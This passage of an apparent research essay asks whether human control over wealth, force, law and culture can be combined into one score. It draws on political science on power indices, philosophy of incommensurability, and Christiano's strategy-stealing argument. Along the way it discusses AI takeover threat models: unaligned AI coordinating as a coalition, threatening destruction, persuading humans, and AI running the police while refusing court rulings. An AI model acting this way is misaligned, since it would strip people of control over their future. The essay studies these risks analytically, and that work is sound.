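# Whether human control over wealth, force, law and culture can be summed in one number

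## What a single measure of human control would be

Many researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) worry that humans could lose control of the world. In some scenarios, AI systems seize power. In others, people and institutions hand over one decision after another, each time for a sensible reason such as speed or cost, until human wishes have little effect on what happens. Researchers call this slower process gradual disempowerment. It is easy to discuss either scenario in terms of amounts, such as how much control humans have left or what fraction of the future will be theirs. But an economy, an army, a legislature and a culture are very different things to control, and it is not obvious that control over them adds up to a total. For example, it is unclear how much control humans would have if they owned most of the world's wealth while AI systems ran the armed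 forces.

If humans owned most of the wealth but did not run the army, people could reasonably disagree about how much control humans had. Someone who thinks that ownership decides how people live could say "most of it", while someone who thinks that whoever runs the army can take the wealth at any time could say "very little". A single number would not settle the disagreement, because somebody would first have to decide how to compute it.

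*Control* is a group's capacity to bring about what it wants in some matter, even when others resist. Here the group is humanity, and the matters fall into four *domains*: wealth, force, law and culture. In each domain humans hold some *share* of the control, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The list of the four shares is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a formula that computes a single number, the *score*, from a profile. For example, the rule could take the average of the four shares, or only the lowest share.

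Wealth, force, law and culture are only one way to divide up human control. This list is close to the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political sources, which the forum post *Extreme Power Concentration* uses to map how AI could concentrate power in few hands. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) has five kinds of power: economic, physical, authoritative (roughly, law and institutions), "epistemic" power over what counts as fact, and "narrative" power over how people interpret the facts. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) follows Kulveit and colleagues in using three systems: the economy, states and culture. Armies and laws presumably both fall under states. The choice of list can change a combined score even when nothing in the world has changed. If all domains get equal weight, culture makes up a quarter of the score on the four-domain list, but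 two fifths on the list in *The Digital Gorilla*, where it covers both epistemic and narrative power.

### Power over others and power to get things done

Control is closely related to power, and philosophers use "power" in at least two senses, which Bales (2024) distinguishes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. One person has *power over* another to the extent that they can get the other to do things they would not otherwise do. A person's *power to* depends on how broad a range of actions they can carry out, and Bales cares most about the capacity to build a flourishing life.

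Domination, Bales's word for illegitimate power over someone, always has a loser, but a gain in power to do things need not have one. If a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, the patients gain years of health in which to do things, so everyone involved has more power to do things than before. Bales uses this distinction to criticize a quick argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it. AI systems are usually expected to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. That reason concerns power to do things, whereas the conclusion that humans will lose power follows directly only if AI systems gain power over them. Bales adds in a footnote that anyone who calls power zero-sum in a quantitative sense would have to reduce gains and losses to a common measure that can be meaningfully summed. Bales avoids that problem, which is reasonable for the paper's purpose,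 but anyone who wants a score for human control has to address it.

A share measures power over others better than it measures power to do things. Suppose humans and AI systems start with equal abilities, and the AI systems then double theirs. The human share drops from one half to one third, yet humans can still do everything they could do before, provided that nobody gets in their way. Whether they have lost anything depends on whether the two sides ever want incompatible things, which is why the definition of control includes the words "including against resistance". *Extreme Power Concentration* suggests that the two notions of power roughly converge for ideological, military and political power, which seem more zero-sum, and diverge for economic power. If that is right, a share of force is easier to interpret than a share of wealth, even though wealth is the domain with the best figures.

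Bales also distinguishes forms of disempowerment. The one closest to a score is *disenfranchisement*, the extent to which humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. It can vary independently of *incapacitation*, the loss of people's power to feed and house themselves, form friendships and construct meaningful lives. A comfortable population with no say in where civilisation is going would be almost completely disenfranchised but only slightly incapacitated.

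*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) complains that people write at length about losing control without establishing what control is. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and then achieve them reliably, or "set and get goals" for short. The condition about foregone conclusions excludes cases like the sunrise, which humans want and get every day but do not control. Setting goals includes re-setting them, since plans fail and wishes change. If AI systems faithfully carried out a programme that humans had chosen twenty years earlier and could no longer amend, the humans would still get what they once asked for, but on this account they would have lost a large part of their control.

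Chin and colleagues also observe that control depends on who has it and at what level. In their example of a delivery company, the company sets the routes and the driver handles the truck. A group can lose control of day-to-day operations while still making the strategic decisions. A single figure for human control over law would have to combine all these levels. They further observe that humans can lose control without AI systems gaining any. When AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms the courts, the courts stop doing what people need from them, although no AI system is deciding cases. The human and AI shares of control in a domain therefore need not sum to 1. If humans hold 0.10 of the control over force, nobody may hold some of the other 0.90.

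### Numbers already in use

People talk as though total influence could be measured. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems growing rich alongside humans would still be a problem because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future" and not just about absolute wealth in the short term. A fraction of influence has to be a fraction of some total, which he did not define in that remark.

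Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put the idea into symbols. They write effective human agency at time $t$ as

$$H_{\text{agency}}(t) \in [0,1],$$

where 0 is the absence of meaningful agency and 1 is strong effective human influence. They call this "conceptual shorthand" and are candid about its limits. The interval has a direction but no calibrated scale and no universal threshold. It leaves open how influence is distributed among people and which decisions remain contestable. These are large omissions. A society at 0.7 could be one where most adults have a real say over most things, or one where a few hundred people have a firm grip and everyone else has none. Nor does a low value show that the loss is permanent, and for that Sienicki and Sienicki use a separate quantity, the probability that humans keep or regain meaningful agency after a given hazardous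 process.

They are even more cautious about the gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, which they define as one quantity minus another while noting that neither has an agreed scalar measure. The subtraction is only figurative until someone defines both quantities on a common scale. For the state of the world as a whole, they use separate numbers for biological survival, civilizational capacity and human agency, which need not share a scale. Human agency is still a single number, though it may combine things that are just as different from each other.

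A number that one could actually compute, at least in a small model world, comes from Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, who propose it as the objective that AI systems should pursue. They begin with a set of goals $g$ that a person might have. For each goal they take the probability $C_g$ that the person would attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power is then

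$$I = \log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta},$$

measured in bits. The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so that reliable abilities count for more than long shots, and Heitzig and Potham favour $\zeta = 2$. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain, without delay, has $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Someone with only an even chance at each of the eight has $\log_2 (8 \times 0.25) = 1$ bit. A further formula combines the people, and it rewards equality: a pair with 3 bits each comes out ahead of a pair with 6 and 0.

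This formula fills one of the gaps in the 0-to-1 shorthand, since the distribution of power among people now affects the result. However, it measures how much power people have to achieve their goals, not their share of influence. If AI systems became vastly more capable but left every human goal as attainable as before, the number would stay the same, though the human share of influence might well shrink. The formula also doesn't divide power into domains. A goal counts the same whether money or soldiers would secure it, so there is no need to add wealth to force. But someone has to supply the set of possible goals and a model of how the world, and the people in it, behave.

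For culture alone, Sahoo proposes a Cultural Human Influence Index, a weighted sum of four parts that each run from 0 to 1. They measure who makes the cultural works people consume, who selects what reaches an audience, how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse the AI-generated output is. The simplest part, interaction, is the time people spend socializing with other people divided by all their social time, so a population that averages three hours a day with humans and one hour with chatbots gets 0.75. Citizen assemblies in each jurisdiction would choose the weights. Even the measure for a single domain can therefore be a composite of smaller measures.

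### What a score would be for

The case for indices is mostly practical. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for a compound measure of the power that different actors have over AI, cites the Human Development Index and the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index of market concentration. Both became influential because they reduce a many-sided concept to one figure that people can use to guide decisions and follow progress. A score for human control could be used to track a trend, compare possible futures or set an alarm level, and these uses have quite different requirements.

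Tracking change over time is the least demanding use of a single measure. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in the RAND Corporation study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, write that no widely accepted metrics exist for the erosion of human decision-making. They want governments and organisations to monitor it over time, because in gradual disempowerment no single change looks catastrophic. If the human share falls in every domain, any sensible rule for combining the domains will give a falling score. The choice of rule starts to matter when humans gain in one domain while losing in another.

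The shares themselves have to measure human control. The forum post *A Few Quick Thoughts on Measuring Disempowerment* warns that figures on AI adoption do not separate empowering uses from disempowering ones. If everybody uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important. Officials who rubber-stamp an AI system's decisions probably have, even though they still sign the paperwork.

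Suppose one policy would keep property in human hands and another would keep humans in command of the military. To choose between them, a government needs to rank futures in which humans control different things, and it cannot do that just by tracking whether a measure of control rises or falls.

An alarm level is the most demanding use of a single measure. An alarm would be useful because, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns, decreases in human control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before humans have ceded their authority. But an alarm at a score of, say, 0.5 makes sense only if the profiles that score 0.5 are all about equally dangerous. Existing proposals tend not to rely on this. Sahoo's scheme requires a regulatory review when any one of the index's four parts falls by more than a set number of percentage points within twelve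 months, regardless of the weighted sum. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation that reflect the needs of each high-stakes domain, such as military applications and democratic governance.

### Two profiles

Two invented profiles make the difficulty concrete.

| Domain | Human share in A | Human share in B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Law | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Culture | 0.80 | 0.60 |
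| Force | 0.10 | 0.60 |

In case A, humans have nearly all the control over wealth, most of the control over law and culture, and almost none over armies and police. In case B, they have a modest majority of the control over all four. A single measure of human control would have to determine which case leaves humans with more control overall.

Profile A leads by 0.30 in wealth and by 0.20 each in law and culture, while profile B leads by 0.50 in force. To say which profile has more human control overall, someone has to decide how much a lead in one domain counts against a lead in another. That decision would be unnecessary if one profile were at least as high as the other in every domain and higher in some.

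Some people may hesitate over this because they doubt that 0.90 of wealth and 0.10 of force are amounts of the same thing. If they are right, no single score is meaningful, and we can only report the four shares. Others may accept the comparison in principle but be unsure which aggregation rule to use, because they don't know how much wealth makes up for the loss of an army, or whether any amount does. The doubt about meaning has to be addressed first, because a formula returns a number for any four inputs, even if they have nothing in common. Resolving it would not settle the choice of rule, since two people could agree that control in all four domains has a common scale and still rank A and B in opposite orders.

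## Whether control in different domains can be compared at all

Political scientists have long argued about whether a country's power can be expressed as one number. Some analysts combine population, economy and armed forces into a single figure, and critics reply that the figure is meaningless. If the critics are right about countries, they are probably right about humanity too, since wealth, force, law and culture differ from one another at least as much as steel output and soldiers do.

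Their case goes roughly like this:

1. Power is a relation between particular actors over particular matters. Nobody is simply powerful.
2. The resources that give people power, such as money, soldiers and reputation, have no common unit.
3. These resources convert poorly into one another, so no exchange rate can stand in for a common unit.
4. A total amount of power therefore has no meaning.

### Power has no currency

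The political scientist David Baldwin gives a full version of this case in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). By "power" he means roughly what Bales calls power over others. A statement about power must therefore specify, or at least imply, who is influencing whom and in what matter. Baldwin calls the people influenced the "domain" of power and the matter its "scope". Wealth, force, law and culture, which this report calls domains, are closer to his scopes.

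Strong countries often fail to get their way with weak ones, as the United States did in Vietnam. A common explanation is that the strong country had the power but lacked the skill or the will to use it. Baldwin distrusts this explanation because it lets an analyst blame any failure on the country's leaders and never revise the original estimate of its power. He thinks it more likely that the country's resources suited a different task. In his words, it held "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nobody can say how much power a stock of weapons gives without knowing what its owner wants to achieve.

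Money makes this problem manageable in economics. The owner of an oil field can sell it and buy a factory, and someone who owes a pharmacist, a farmer and the tax office can pay them all from one account. Baldwin finds no counterpart to money in politics. A country that can deter a nuclear attack cannot easily trade that ability for leadership of the developing world. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, traces a similar point to the French scholar Raymond Aron, who observed that money is both a standard of value and a means of exchange. Economists can put very different aims on one scale because people trade them for money, but students of politics have no such trade to observe.

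Political resources can even become liabilities. A candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened voters with nuclear attack would certainly lose, and Baldwin thinks that owning nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. This is a bigger problem for a total than poor conversion is. More money is almost always better, but if more of a political resource can reduce its owner's influence over some matters, then counting it as a positive amount in a total is a mistake for those matters.

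Baldwin's example of how not to measure power is a formula by Ray Cline, a former senior official of the Central Intelligence Agency:

$$P = (C + E + M) \times (S + W).$$

Here $C$ stands for population and territory, $E$ for economic capability, $M$ for military capability, $S$ for strategic purpose and $W$ for the will to pursue a national strategy. Cline's calculation gave the United States 35 units of power and the Soviet Union 67.5. Part of the gap came from strategic purpose, which he scored at 0.3 for the Americans and 0.8 for the Soviets because he gave high marks for clear plans of international aggrandizement. The formula takes almost no account of whom each country might be trying to influence, or over what.

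Nearly half a century later, Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, restated the objection for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He calls it a "category mistake" to read a composite index as a country's general ability to impose its will. Such indices add up capabilities, which are not yet power. A bottle of whisky can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker. Capabilities are also hard to measure well. When Nigeria revised its economic statistics in 2014, its measured gross domestic product (GDP) rose by 89 percent overnight. Kitchen notes that several power formulas would make the country almost twice as powerful as the day before. He accepts that composite figures help scholars who build theories about the causes of major wars, but he objects mainly to governments using them to make policy.

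Kitchen describes two conditions under which a total might work. The first is that capabilities convert easily into one another, which would make their different kinds matter less. The second is that a single issue dominates international politics, which would let analysts weight every capability by its effect on that issue. He thinks neither condition holds. Baldwin named much the same pair in 1979, and Guzzini also dismisses both as unrealistic.

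### How much of this carries over to human control

The claim that power is a relation seems right, and the words "including against resistance" in the definition of control already account for this. The human share in a domain shows who has control and roughly over what, but not who is resisting. Guzzini retells an example in which a sentry points a gun at an intruder and orders him to halt. If the intruder is a soldier who obeys sentries out of habit, the gun makes no difference. If he wants to die, the gun gives the sentry no power over him. The meaning of a human share of 0.60 in force would likewise depend on whether the AI systems try to avoid being shut down or don't care.

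The premise that every claim about power must be tied to one relationship and one matter rules out too much if taken strictly. Guzzini points out that it makes the question "Who governs?" hard to answer for a society as a whole. It would also make "humans have lost control of the world" as meaningless as "humans have 0.6 of the control", though most people understand the first sentence well enough to worry about it. Baldwin is less strict and allows rough generalisations within broad areas, as long as scepticism grows with the breadth of the area. Law is very broad, so by his standard a human share of 0.80 in law deserves a lot of scepticism but may still mean something.

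Using shares also answers part of the objection about liabilities. If humans used their armies to force AI systems to obey and lost the cooperation their economy depended on, the loss would appear as a lower human share of wealth. Cline's formula has no such check, because it counts tanks and people rather than measuring what a country can do with them.

The lack of a common unit is a harder problem. Measuring human control in every domain as a share from 0 to 1 does not supply one. A tenth of the world's wealth and a tenth of its armed force are the same fraction of different things, like a tenth of a country's voters and a tenth of its rainfall. The scales may not even be of the same type. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, distinguish ratio scales such as mass, on which one thing can be twice another, from interval scales such as Celsius,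 on which only differences can be compared in this way, and ordinal scales, which give only an order. Wealth measured in money has a ratio scale, but control over culture may have only an ordinal one.

Suppose researchers can only rank amounts of control over law and culture, so that 0.80 just means "higher than 0.60". They could then change profile A's scores in both domains from 0.80 to 0.65 without changing any fact about the world. Profile A's plain average would drop from 0.65 to 0.575, and profile B, with an average of 0.60, would overtake it because of a change in notation.

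A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya generalizes this problem. It shows that when dimensions have different types of scale, no rule for ranking things overall can satisfy a certain set of plausible conditions. These include that two things equal in every dimension are equal overall, and that the ranking of two things depends only on how those two do, whatever else is being ranked. Hedden and Nebel argue that the theorem relies on too restrictive a view of how measurement limits aggregation, and that overall comparisons remain possible. If they are right, the theorem does not rule out a score for human control. However, they do not offer a rule for producing one, and they doubt that one method suits every concept.

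The same difficulty can arise inside a single domain. Kitchen finds that adding up works best in economics, finance and technology, where the parts have money values. In military matters, he sees no obvious way to combine ships, satellites and cyber weapons without first estimating what sort of conflict to expect. Anyone who says that humans hold 0.10 of the control over force has therefore made an assumption about the sort of conflict.

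Baldwin concedes that one could rank resources by their fungibility, meaning how easily control of one kind converts into control of another. Money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats would come near the top, and hula hoops and two-headed goats near the bottom. He adds that no political resource is nearly as fungible as money. But he presents low fungibility as a working assumption for the international politics of his day, which analysts should modify as they find evidence against it. His argument cannot settle in advance the factual question of whether wealth would buy force, or force would seize wealth, in a world full of capable AI systems.

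Even if control in one domain converts poorly into control in another, the two might still be comparable. Nobody can exchange a strong heart for strong bones, yet one person can be healthier overall than another. D'Ambrosio and Hedden discuss many words like "healthy" in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. People also ask which of two countries is more democratic when one has fairer elections and the other protects basic liberties better. "More human control" seems to be the same sort of phrase. An exchange rate would be a convenient way to find a common measure, but people make many overall comparisons without one.

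Guzzini reports a related reply from the political scientist Robert Art, who observes that leaders sometimes get a rough sense of each other's capabilities even without a clean measure. Guzzini answers that such estimates work only because the leaders share a convention about what counts. That seems fair, and it weakens the case for a score without making one useless. Governments could agree on a convention for measuring human control and follow it for years, but their agreement would not make a score of 0.5 dangerous or safe.

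### The long-run future as the single issue

Kitchen's other condition, that one issue dominates, may suit human control better than it suits foreign policy. Countries build different kinds of capabilities because they have many purposes. Christiano's remark about influence over the future seems to concern something closer to a single issue, which is who decides how the long-run future goes. If humans and AI systems wanted incompatible things from that future, each domain would matter to the extent that it helped humans get their way. The probability that humans get their way would then be a common unit.

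Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose analysts judge that in open fighting humans would prevail with probability 0.3 starting from profile A and 0.7 starting from profile B. If the dispute stayed within courts, markets and public debate, the figures would be 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Let $q$ be the probability of open fighting, and assume that it is the same for both profiles. Then

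$$P_A = 0.3q + 0.8(1-q) = 0.8 - 0.5q,$$

$$P_B = 0.7q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.6 + 0.1q.$$

Profile B gives humans the better chance whenever $q$ is greater than one third. Two people could disagree about whether A or B is better just because one expects fighting and the other does not, without either having to say how many factories an army is worth.

A dominant issue can supply a common scale, but that doesn't mean each domain has a fixed weight, because the probabilities are assigned to whole profiles, which are combinations of shares across the domains. Control over the courts may be worth a lot when the police enforce their rulings and very little when they don't. If so, the value of a share in law depends on the share in force.

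It is also unclear whether the long-run future is one issue. It could be, if some early struggle settled everything that came afterwards. But if the future consists of many separate decisions, about energy, settlement in space, the creation of new minds and so on, different parties may win different ones, and we would again face Baldwin's question of which matter we are discussing. People also want control for reasons that have little to do with the far future. Parents may want a say in how their children's school is run whatever happens in a thousand years. A score based on the odds of winning a contest over the long-run future would therefore describe only that contest, not human control in general, and at present any estimate of those odds would mostly be a guess.

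### More, less, equal or none of these

Philosophers also discuss a more general version of the worry about units. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Two values are *incommensurable* if no scale with units measures both. Two things are *incomparable* if no positive relation, such as "better", "worse" or "equally good", holds between them. Things that share no unit may still be comparable, since someone can rank one above another without saying by how much, or while giving only a rough range for the difference. The critics' second premise is therefore not enough to establish their conclusion.

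A missing unit may also be found later. In Chang's history of the term "incommensurable", the original example was the side and the diagonal of a square, whose lengths the Pythagoreans could not express as a ratio of whole numbers. Both lengths fit on the scale of real numbers.

The *small-improvement argument* goes further, because it casts doubt on the ranking itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with an example from Joseph Raz. A person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better than the other. If the two were equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But a small improvement does not seem to make the legal career the better choice, so the two were not equal.

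The same steps work for profiles A and B. Some people will say, on reflection, that neither profile leaves humans with more control. Now raise the human share of law in A from 0.80 to 0.81 to get A+. A+ is better than A, since it is higher in one domain and lower in none. If A and B were equal, A+ would therefore be better than B. But anyone torn between A and B will probably still be torn between A+ and B, because an extra 0.01 in law hardly affects whether control over wealth, law and culture makes up for control over force.

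If the argument is sound, every possible score would misdescribe some pairs of profiles, whatever weights it used. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so scores cannot represent a relation that is neither more, nor less, nor equal.

One reply is that one of the two profiles may leave humans with more control, and people mistake not knowing which one for there being no answer. This is more plausible for control than for careers, because human control depends on facts that the four shares leave out, such as whether the AI systems that run the armies in profile A would ever disobey a court.

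Another reply is that the comparison is vague. "Bald" has borderline cases that counting hairs cannot resolve, and "more control" may have them too. D'Ambrosio and Hedden trace this sort of vagueness to the rule for combining the dimensions. When a word's meaning permits several rules and they disagree about a pair, it is indeterminate which of the two ranks higher. They favour the view that one is still at least as high as the other, even though it is indeterminate which. They illustrate this with a series of people, each with a slightly better heart than the one before, who are all compared with a man whose bones are stronger than theirs. The last person in the series is healthier than he is and the first is not, but there is no clear point at which the answer changes.

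Human control behaves in much the same way. If the human share of force in profile A rises by 0.01 at a time, it reaches 0.60 after fifty steps. The new profile then equals B in force and is higher in everything else, so it plainly has more human control. Someone who thought B had more at the start has to accept that the order changed at some step, but nobody could defend picking the twenty-third step over the twenty-fourth.

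Chang has a different explanation. She thinks two things can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls *parity*. Her example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields differ too much for them to be exactly equal. But Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang finds it hard to believe that one small step could make two comparable artists incomparable. We can construct a similar series for profile A. If we lower its shares of wealth, law and culture bit by bit to 0.60, B ends up equal to it in those domains and far ahead in force. If small steps never destroy comparability, the original A is also comparable with B.

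For control, vagueness seems the best of these explanations, with ignorance accounting for part of the hesitation. Nobody has defined "human control" tightly enough to fix one rule for combining the domains, so the phrase probably has no sharp boundaries. An additional kind of relation seems unnecessary when ordinary vagueness would produce the same hesitation. Philosophers disagree about this, and John Broome's best-known argument for the vagueness view depends on a principle to which others have found many counterexamples. The practical difference between the views is modest. If the comparison is vague, a score is one of several acceptable ways to make the phrase precise, and a lead of 0.65 to 0.60 may only reflect which way somebody picked.

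### Comparisons that do not need a common unit

One profile can be ranked above another without comparing domains if it is ahead in some domains and behind in none. An ordinal scale for each domain is enough, because only the order within each domain matters.

Near misses are often clear as well. Suppose a profile has a human share of 0.62 in wealth and 0.10 in law, culture and force. It is 0.02 above B in wealth and 0.50 below B in each of the other three domains. A weighted average would put it ahead of B only if wealth had more than 96 percent of the weight. Someone who thinks "more control" is vague can still say that B is ahead here, because every precise definition that anyone is likely to defend puts B ahead.

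Comparing profiles domain by domain also guards against a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes for careers. If a person may choose either of two options whenever neither is better, a series of permitted choices can leave them with something plainly worse than what they started with. Suppose a government moves from profile A to a profile with 0.58 in every domain, because it cannot say that this is a loss. Later it moves, for the same reason, to a profile with 0.85 of wealth, 0.75 of law, 0.75 of culture and 0.08 of force. Neither step looked like a clear loss of human control, but the final profile is lower than A in all four domains. To notice this, the government would have to compare each new profile with all the earlier ones, not just the previous one.

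When each of two profiles is higher than the other in some domains, as with A and B, they can still be compared relative to a stated purpose. Chang argues that things can be compared only in some particular respect, and that "value" alone is usually too empty to serve as one. An emergency doctor who works sixteen hours a day instead of twenty, and uses some of the extra time to eat good meals, has not made a mistake about what matters, even though saving lives seems more important than eating well. The importance of each depends on what is at stake in the particular choice.

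"Human control overall" may be empty in the same way until somebody says what the control is for. If the purpose is to resist an attempt to seize power by force, B probably leaves humans better placed. If AI systems stay peaceful and the purpose is for people to earn a living and run their own institutions, A does. If the purpose is to repeal a law that people have come to regret, A has the higher share, though that might not help if the AI systems that run the police refused to apply the change. Each of these comparisons makes sense, and evidence could change someone's mind about it. A weighted average also relies on a purpose, even if its designers never state one, because they can't decide how much weight to give law without some idea of what control over law is for.

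## Adding up shares with weights

The simplest aggregation rule is the *weighted arithmetic mean*. Someone chooses a weight for each domain so that the four weights sum to 1, multiplies each human share by its weight, and adds up the results:

$$S = w_W x_W + w_L x_L + w_C x_C + w_F x_F.$$

Here $x_W$, $x_L$, $x_C$ and $x_F$ are the human shares of wealth, law, culture and force, and each $w$ is the weight of that domain. With equal weights of 0.25, profile A scores 0.65 and profile B scores 0.60. By this measure humans have a little more control in profile A, even though they have almost no control over armies and police there.

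That lead depends heavily on the weight of force. Suppose force has weight $w$ and the other three domains share the rest equally. Profile A's average share in those three domains is 0.833, so

$$S_A = 0.833(1-w) + 0.10w = 0.833 - 0.733w,$$

while B scores 0.60 whatever the weights are. The two scores are equal when $w$ is about 0.32. Someone who gives force 30 percent of the weight will put A ahead, and someone who gives it 35 percent will put B ahead. Dividing the remaining weight unequally moves the crossing point, but not very far: to 0.29 if wealth gets none of it and to 0.375 if wealth gets all of it. So two people can disagree a lot about law and culture and still agree about A and B, provided that they roughly agree about force.

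Weights act as exchange rates between domains. With equal weights, humans who give up 0.10 of force and gain 0.10 of wealth keep the same score, whatever shares they started with. In case A, they could give up their last 0.10 of force, gain the last 0.10 of wealth, and still score 0.65, even though they would then have all of the wealth and none of the force. A weighted average sets no limit on this *compensation*, in which a high share in one domain makes up for a low share in another.

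### The argument for a single share of influence

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a serious argument that one share is enough to measure human control. In his example, an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI. Humans together should therefore keep about 99% of all influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, who made it for "unit-sum" games, in which the players divide a fixed total.

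The argument assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of *flexible* influence. Flexible influence is influence that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The humans need AI systems of their own that can find equally good plans, but they don't need to spy on the AI and imitate it. This is easy to picture for making money, since an AI that works for humans can make the same investments and put the profits in a different bank account.

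If the premise were true, a share of influence would be a forecast of how much of the future humans will get, and its meaning wouldn't depend on anyone's convention.

However, the argument starts from a share of "resources", as though these were all one kind of thing. The symmetry holds only if each human group has roughly the same mix of resources as the AI. That is possible if humans hold 0.99 of every domain, but then any weighted average is 0.99, so the weights don't matter. It isn't possible in case A. Suppose AI systems hold everything there that humans don't: 0.10 of the wealth, 0.20 of law, 0.20 of culture and 0.90 of the force. Humans have only a ninth as much force as the AI systems, so they can't form even one group with this mix, and they can't use any strategy that begins with sending in the army. The argument therefore best supports a single share when the profile is even, as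 in B, which is where a single share least needs support. Extending the argument to A would also require showing that humans could readily exchange wealth for force.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats "power" as one quantity, of which humanity now has 100%. If humans mistakenly give 10% to an AI system, they can divide the rest into nine equal parts and do with each whatever the AI does with its tenth. An analogy with money shows what happens if they can't match the AI. Two investors start with \$50 each. One doubles their money every year and the other triples it. After five years, the slower investor's share has fallen from half to about 12%. The post later describes power as a different thing for different sets of values. For example, if all humans were dead, an AI system's power might increase, but humanity's would not. If the two sides are accumulating different things,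 there is no single total for them to have shares of.

### Strategies that humans could not copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If people can build capable AI systems but can't make them work for human goals, they have no way to match an unaligned AI. Several other failures concern particular domains, and these are the ones that cause trouble for a weighted average.

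In culture, the problem is that people may be easier to persuade of a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, than of subtler values. Anyone whose values happen to spread easily then has a strategy that others lack. Opponents can also use persuasion against humans who have loyal AI systems. If an AI's goal is to do whatever Paul wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing what Paul wants. Paul could protect himself by talking to people only under tightly controlled conditions, but he may not be willing to live like that.

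With force, the problem is threats. In Christiano's example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this. If the threat works, a share of 0.01 becomes 0.50. Humans also have physical vulnerabilities that software doesn't, such as to engineered plagues, although Christiano notes that AI systems depend on complex infrastructure that might be just as fragile.

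For law, he imagines a parliament with obscure rules that allow some manoeuvres only one set of values can benefit from. Strategy-stealing might then be possible only for groups that could set up a different parliament, and he isn't sure even they could do it. A human share of 0.80 in law could therefore be worth much less than it appears if the other 0.20 includes the procedural powers needed for those manoeuvres.

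Poor coordination and competing priorities can weaken humans in every domain at once. Suppose AI systems hold a 1% share and humans hold 99%. AI systems with explicit goals may easily agree on a compromise and act as one coalition, while humans may fail to form 99 coalitions that work equally well. People also want things other than influence over the distant future. If the AI systems spend their whole share on the long run and humans spend only a tenth of theirs, the AI systems account for $1/(1+9.9)$, or about 9 percent, of the total effort.

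Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, as long as people keep looking at how it could fail. He adds that, besides copying the minority's strategy, a large majority can simply stop the minority from doing harm.

Others think the approximation is poor. Wei Dai, commenting under Christiano's post, objected that an AI which defers to its users' short-term preferences will also defer to their mistakes, including their failure to understand a subtle strategy. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that well-behaved AI systems would in many scenarios fail to stop dangerous ones, partly because attack is easier than defence and people wouldn't trust the good systems enough. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, concludes that the assumption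 may well be false in important ways. His main example is "locusts", agents that value consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. They might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which nobody who wanted to use the galaxy would do. He also mentions competitors who are willing to lie and steal when good agents are not.

Wei Dai returned to the subject in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, which describes a small game between two players, at most one of whom can win. The cautious player values their own victory at 3, the other's victory at 2, and a disaster, in which both lose, at 0. The reckless player values their own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The cautious player moves first. They can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives them a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If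 they pass, the reckless player gets the same choice. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

The reckless player would press, since $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ is more than the 1.5 they would get on average by passing. The cautious player can foresee this. Pressing first is worth 1.8 to them, passing is worth $0.6 \times 2 = 1.2$, and surrendering is worth 2, so they surrender. The reckless player wins everything without pressing the button, although the two had the same options and odds and differ only in how much they mind a disaster, which shares of resources don't measure.

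Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had nearly solved alignment, the situation would be close to unit-sum for anyone who cares mainly about long-run resources. Another commenter pointed out that only about two of Christiano's eleven failures involve games that aren't unit-sum, so the example covers a small part of the subject. Both replies seem right, but people want a score for human control mostly for the period before anyone has solved alignment, and many of them care about much more than long-run resources. For that period, the critics have the better case, and a share of resources is at best a starting point for a forecast.

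### When one trade-off depends on a third domain

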